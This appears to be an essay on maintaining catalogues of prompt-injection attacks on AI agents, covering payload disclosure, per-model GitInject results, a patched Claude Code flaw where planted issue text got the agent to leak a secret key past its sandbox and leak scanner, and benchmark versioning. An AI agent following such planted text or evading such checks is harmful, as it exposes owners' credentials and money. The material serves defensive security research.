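Supporters of full disclosure argue first that other people need the payload to check a reported attack. *We cannot simulate AI security research*, by GitInject's developers, calls for fully reproducible reports, so its checklist includes the exact payload. Without the payload, readers may be unable to tell a real attack from an exaggerated one.

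Defenders also need attacks to test against. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) includes about 15,300 injection texts collected from live websites, and argues that withholding them would stop developers from testing and fixing their agents. The argument is particularly strong here because attackers wrote these texts and had already put them online. The paper leaves out the web addresses, however, so readers can test an agent on the texts but can't check how common such injections are.

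Another argument for publishing is that secrecy protects little when the method is already public. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* uses this argument to justify releasing code for two well-documented attack methods, which organisations can use to test their agents at scale. Isbarov and colleagues similarly point out that attackers can find vulnerable workflows by reading public files. But even when the method is known, publishing a working payload saves attackers the time it took to find.

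That saving is the main argument for restriction. The FORGE researchers withhold the parts that would most directly make an attack easier. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in chat models, omits the exact prompts because they could help attackers "without commensurate research benefit". Other researchers can request the prompts, but this reasoning undervalues verification, which is a research benefit. Restriction probably does little to stop skilled attackers, who can write a new payload from the description, but it does more to stop the many people who could only copy one.

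The case for restricting publication is stronger when a payload works on several models. In the competition, attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others too. Publishing such a payload after one company has fixed its product could expose users of a dozen other products whose makers may never have received a warning.

There is much less reason to withhold the rest of a test, because the scenario, the scorer, the harmless baseline and the results for each scenario give an attacker little help, and readers need them to judge the claim. A catalogue could include these by default and each payload case by case, depending on whether a fix exists, how many products the payload affects and how much its wording matters. For a withheld payload, it could include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. If the payload becomes public later, readers can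 use the hash to check that its text hasn't changed.

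## Keeping the catalogue current as deployments change

An attack success rate describes an agent as it was on the day of the test. A month later, the same product may run a different model in a different harness with different default settings. A catalogue entry can then list an attack as working when it no longer does, or as failed when it now works.

### Five ways a result goes out of date

A rerun can show that something has changed, but several causes can produce the same drop in the success rate. These causes are easier to tell apart if the tester recorded what the model did as well as the final effect.

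| What changed | How it shows in the results | What to run to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The model stops writing the harmful tool call, or starts to | The old model in the new harness |
| A patched harness | Models still write the call, but the effect no longer follows | The new model in the old harness |
| Different default permissions | The agent never starts, or the thing the attacker wants isn't there | The same versions with the old settings |
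| A new feature that opens a channel | Nothing changes in the old tests | A new test for that channel |
| Payloads learned in training | Saved payloads fail, but new ones for the same technique work | Freshly written payloads |

Companies often release a new model and a patched harness together, so the best check is to run all four combinations of old and new, if the old versions still exist.

A change to a default setting may protect only new projects. In most of the GitHub workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested, the step that copies a project's files also leaves an access token among them. The Gemini workflow switches this off, so an attack that looks for the token there fails even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. If another vendor made the same change to its example workflow, older projects that had copied the previous version would still expose the token, and a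 catalogue that tested only the new default would miss them. Wang, Hou and colleagues traced 93 flaws to one outdated GitHub template, which suggests that such copies can be common.

Of the changes that make a catalogue outdated, new features are the hardest to notice because the old tests keep giving the same results while the risk grows. During the GitInject study, the ways to configure the tested agents expanded from Markdown files to include custom commands in another file format and custom tools written in two programming languages. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these additions, so the catalogue shouldn't list them as working attacks. But the researchers point out that a defence which removes only Markdown files from a contribution wouldn't cover the additions, and that each vendor decides which files its agent trusts. Somebody has to read the vendors' release notes, because rerunning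 the existing tests won't reveal new channels.

In tests by Nasr and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini never followed injections that used AgentDojo's standard template, but injections with new wording often succeeded. Training on public payloads may explain this difference, though general training against simple injections could also produce it.

New wording may not be enough to reveal what a model has learned in training. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a model could improve by learning what a benchmark looks like, without seeing any of its test items. This is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to write some new scenarios as well as new payloads. They also describe a hypothetical benchmark of software flaws from 2024, on which an agent trained in 2026 scores higher because its training data includes the published fixes. Leaked answers make an agent look more capable in that test, but in a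 hijacking test they lower the attack success rate, which can be mistaken for progress.

### Nine models, two channels

GitInject's results by model version illustrate how unevenly an entry can age. Each attack either worked in all five runs or failed in all five, and the table shows the number that worked.

| Model | Through pull request or issue text | Through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
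| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-opus-4-7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The newest Claude and GPT models in the table resist both configuration-file attacks, while the newest Gemini model complies with both. Someone who tested only Claude and GPT might have marked the entry as fixed. The newest Gemini model no longer follows the one pull-request attack that worked on its two predecessors. That attack asked the reviewer to approve flawed code, and Gemini still complies when the same request is in a configuration file.

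Comparisons between versions are also hard to interpret. Opus is a more capable line of models than Sonnet or Haiku, so the difference between claude-opus-4-7 and the Sonnet and Haiku models may come from model size, the later date or something else. The step from gpt-5 to gpt-5.4 is closer to a simple upgrade. Isbarov and colleagues say their results don't separate the effects of capability, training and system prompts, and that two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. They conclude only that a defender can't count on the next model to close the channel, which seems right.

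The harness gives an outsider's configuration file the owner's authority whichever model is running, so when claude-opus-4-7 resists the attack, the protection comes from the model. An owner who switches to claude-haiku-4-5 to save money becomes vulnerable again, even though the harness hasn't changed. An entry should list such an attack as open in the harness and record which models resisted it and when. All three companies have released newer models since, so the entry would already need rows for those.

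GitInject's attack that runs up the owner's bill is less likely than its other attacks to go out of date as models get better at resisting injection. It gets the agent to keep working, which is what the agent is meant to do, so a model that ignores planted commands may still be vulnerable. The attack worked in all five runs against claude-opus-4-7, gpt-5 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview.

Keeping a table like this current takes fairly little time. A new Claude model would need to be tested against seven of GitInject's attacks on GitHub, with five runs of each. At one to two minutes per run, the 35 runs would take 35 to 70 minutes, so a maintainer could do them on the day of a release. Checking the surprising results takes much more work.

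### A flaw in Claude Code, from report to patch

One vulnerability in Anthropic's coding agent shows what should happen to a catalogue entry after a fix. In June 2026 Microsoft published a report on the version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub workflows. An attacker only had to write an issue or comment that the agent would read, in a project whose workflow outsiders could start. This exposed the secret key that the project's owner uses to pay for the model, and possibly other credentials on the same machine.

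Anthropic had anticipated something like this, so when outsiders can start the workflow, the harness runs shell commands in a sandbox and removes credentials from what those commands can access. But the agent's separate file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the same process that held the key. In Microsoft's lab, planted text got the model to use this tool instead of the shell. The text also overcame the model's tendency not to print credentials and evaded GitHub's automatic scan for leaked keys.

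Microsoft first gave a frontier model access to a machine running the agent, but an hour of automated searching produced nothing useful. The researchers then gave the model the source code and directed its work, which uncovered the flaw. A catalogue that relies on automated searches of finished products would probably have missed it.

Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026. Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks reads of certain sensitive system files. The version number makes the entry unusually precise, because an owner can compare it with the installed version. But the report doesn't give the number of runs or a success rate, so it doesn't show how often the attack worked before the fix.

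The patch blocks this proof of concept but not the technique behind it. Microsoft maps the attack to several ATLAS techniques, including prompt injection and tool invocation, neither of which depends on a particular version of Claude Code. A catalogue should mark the demonstration as fixed in 2.1.128 but keep it as a regression test, which checks whether an old flaw has come back.

A later release could undo this fix. Microsoft describes it as a block on certain files, not as a move of the reading tool into the sandbox, so developers who rewrite that tool or add another have to remember the block. A regression test can catch a missing block if they forget. It also helps owners who haven't updated, or who wrongly think they have.

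The old version is useful as a control. The attack should succeed on the last release before 2.1.128 and fail on 2.1.128. If it fails on both, the test may have stopped working, perhaps because a newer model now refuses the planted text. In that case, the failure on 2.1.128 would not show whether the patch works.

A second test can avoid this problem by leaving out the model. A program plants a fake key, calls the reading tool directly and checks whether the tool returns the key. This takes seconds and gives the same result every time. The full attack is still worth running because it covers the whole route from an outsider's comment to the leaked key, but the direct test shows much more clearly whether the harness still has its fix.

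New permissions can also make an old entry relevant again. Microsoft advises owners never to let one workflow combine three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent with only two of these may be fairly safe from a known attack. An owner who grants the third should first run the tests that used to be irrelevant.

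### How ATLAS keeps up

MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly. In 2024 it published updates in January, March and October, leaving a seven-month gap while agents were changing quickly. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS is now updated monthly and that outsiders can more easily propose techniques, mitigations and case studies.

In September 2025, MITRE's catalogue had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. That release included new techniques for agents, developed with the security company Zenity. Version 2026.05, dated May 27, 2026, had 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). The number of techniques had grown 53% in about eight months. Expel also counted 101 techniques in August, so either the summer releases added none or Expel was using an older version.

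Growth like this can make a company's testing look worse even when its tests haven't changed. A team with a test for all 66 techniques in September 2025 could have reported complete coverage. In May 2026, the same tests would cover at most 66 of 101 techniques, or 65%. Any coverage claim therefore needs to state the catalogue's version as well as its name. Even specialists can get this slightly wrong. Baek and colleagues cite ATLAS version 2026.01 with an access date of September 2026, although version 2026.05 had been out for months.

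Even monthly releases can be slow after a serious incident. Cunningham and Dotter describe a first rapid-response report, a faster format for analysing new attacks. This was probably MITRE's OpenClaw investigation, announced on February 9, 2026, six days after the last of the four attacks it covers. Sundar (2026) reports in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS, drew the sequence of steps in each and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on.

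It is sensible to retest chokepoints first. If several attacks need the agent to accept a change to its own configuration, testing that step after an update gives early information about all of them. The word "likeliest" in Sundar's title is harder to justify, because researchers produced all four cases within ten days, on one product. A step that recurs in them may reflect how OpenClaw works or what those researchers like to look for.

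MITRE updates its older catalogue, ATT&CK, less often. *Version History* lists a major release about every six months, in April and October, with smaller ones in between to fix typos and correct data. MITRE also keeps the old versions online. According to MITRE, the October 2026 release comes with both a human-readable and a machine-readable list of changes. A team that has linked its tests to techniques can use the machine-readable list to find which links need attention. Such a list is even more useful for ATLAS, because monthly releases mean up to twelve rounds of checks a year.

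The same release brought back a technique for attacking mobile phones that ATT&CK had last included in version 11. Old attacks can become relevant again, so a catalogue should retire entries without deleting them.

### A basket of attacks, like a price index

A test set that never changes ends up measuring how agents handle outdated attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues recall that researchers kept using intrusion-detection data from the 1990s for more than a decade, although it had become obsolete within two years. But constantly changing the test set makes it impossible to compare results from one year to the next.

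In May 2026 Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed treating a security benchmark like a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods and updates the basket as people's buying habits change. A benchmark would have a representative set of tasks that changes as systems and attacks do. They consider it more practical to combine a stable set of tasks, for comparison over time, with a live set drawn from recent flaws and competitions. They mostly have in mind tests of agents that look for software flaws, but the idea carries over easily to tests of whether agents can be hijacked.

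To see what can go wrong, suppose a catalogue has a basket of 100 attacks, with 50 in a stable core and 50 that the maintainers replace every quarter. They test version A of an assistant in April, then test both version A and the new version B in July. Assume that they repeat each attack often enough for chance variation to be negligible.

| Test | Core | Changing part | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
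| Version A, April basket | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 15% |
| Version A, July basket | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30% |
| Version B, July basket | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 20% |

Version A's rate doubles between April and July because the maintainers added stronger attacks to the basket. The assistant itself is unchanged, and it fails against 10 of the 50 core attacks both times.

The worse mistake would be to compare A's published result from April with B's from July. The rate rises from 15% to 20%, so the new version appears less secure. On the same July basket, however, B's rate is a third lower than A's. To continue the April series, the maintainers can multiply the old rate by the ratio between the two versions on the new basket:

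15% × (20 / 30) = 10%

This linked figure assumes that B's advantage would have been proportionally the same on the April basket, which may be wrong. It is still much better than plotting 15% and 20% on the same chart. The method also requires one overlapping test of the old version on the new basket.

In the separate columns, B halves successful attacks in the core but cuts them by only a quarter in the changing part. B might be better at resisting older kinds of attack, or it might have trained on the core, which has been public for longer. New payloads for the core's techniques would help to distinguish these explanations, and a maintainer could keep part of the core private to make such training less likely.

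Statisticians can make a price index representative by asking households what they buy and weighting the basket accordingly. Nobody has a similar survey of attacks on agents, so for now any weighting is a judgement by the maintainers. They should publish it and report each technique's result separately, so that a reader who cares mainly about email can ignore the rest.

The changing part also needs a regular supply of new attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues mention competitions with fresh challenges every few months, automatic generation from databases of known flaws, and agents that write tests for other agents. They warn that the last method can become circular if the agent writing the tests has the same blind spots as the agent being tested. GitInject came close to this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested candidate attacks and was also one of the tested models. Isbarov and colleagues ran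 every suggestion before reporting it, which removes false alarms but can't add attacks that the model didn't suggest.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also consider testing agents against live systems, as bug bounties do. They acknowledge that this is less safe and makes results harder to compare. Using isolated copies of a real platform, as GitInject does, avoids much of the danger.

### What to record with each run

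Linking old and new results is possible only if somebody wrote down what each test ran on. A good model is Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrap*, a benchmark of 141 tasks in which an agent uses third-party skills. In 91 of the tasks the skill contains an attack, and the other 50 are harmless. Each set of results comes with a manifest, a file that records:

- the snapshot of the benchmark
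- the model's identifier
- the version of the adapter that connects the benchmark to the agent's harness
- the date of the run
- a hash of the configuration

The hash shows whether two runs used the same configuration, but nobody can recover the settings from it. Zhuang and colleagues therefore also release the configuration, including the tool rules, the sandbox rules, and any files containing the user's standing instructions.

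Their results show why the model's name isn't enough. With a minimal set of tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell for 17 of the 91 attacks and explicitly blocked 30. Inside Claude Code, it fell for 33 and blocked 56. Both numbers rose because the agent got further with its work. With minimal tools, 39 runs showed no sign of either the attack or a defence, compared with none inside Claude Code. An update that makes a harness more capable could therefore raise the attack success rate even if the model's judgement stays the same.

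Successful attacks on Claude Haiku rose from 27 to 72, but the size of the increase is very uncertain because 56 of its 91 runs with minimal tools were inconclusive.

The evidence on users' own settings is weaker. Zhuang and colleagues gave Claude Code the standing instructions of an imaginary developer who hates confirmation requests and keeps passwords in the code. Blocked attacks fell from 56 to 52, and successful ones from 33 to 31. They present this as a material change, but a difference of four tasks out of 91 could easily be chance. Such settings are still worth recording, since doing so takes no effort and they may have a stronger effect on another model.

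AgentTrap's manifest would need a few additions for a catalogue. It should record the version of the harness, because the adapter's version may not identify it and the Claude Code patch shows that a single release can change whether an attack works. It should also record the versions of outside tools. Baek and colleagues note that a tool can be harmless when installed and turn malicious in a later update. Each result should also include the version of the catalogue entry it tested, because maintainers sometimes merge, split or reword entries.

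A full record still doesn't make an old test repeatable. Anyone can pin GitInject to a particular revision of its code, but Isbarov and colleagues warn that this doesn't preserve the outside services the original runs used. The code sends its text to a model on a company's servers, and the company can retire that model or change the filters around it. GitHub can change how its machines work. The workflows also refer to some shared components by a label, such as a major version number, and a component's owner can move the label to newer code. A tester can prevent that by naming an exact revision of the component, but can't control changes made by GitHub or the model's provider.

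There are partial remedies. The tester can include one open-weight model in every round and keep a copy of it. Because that model stays the same, any change in its results must come from the harness, the platform or the test. For a hosted model, the tester can run the old and new versions side by side before the company withdraws the old one. Baek and colleagues suggest saving snapshots of the environment and replaying them. This works well as long as the new agent makes the same tool calls as the old one, but a recording contains no response to a different call. Baek and colleagues leave open how benchmarks can stay comparable with their own past results while models, tools and environments change.

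Complete traces stay usable longest because they don't depend on any service. Zhuang and colleagues publish theirs with the evidence for each verdict, so a later team can rescore the old runs under a new definition of success. They also decided what would indicate success for each attack before running it, which kept them from counting whatever looked suspicious afterwards.

The scorer can drift as well. AgentTrap uses GPT-5.4-mini, also a hosted model, to judge outcomes that a program can't check. Before each new round, a maintainer can have the current judge score a fixed set of old, hand-checked traces. If its verdicts have changed, the new results need correcting before anyone compares them with the old ones.
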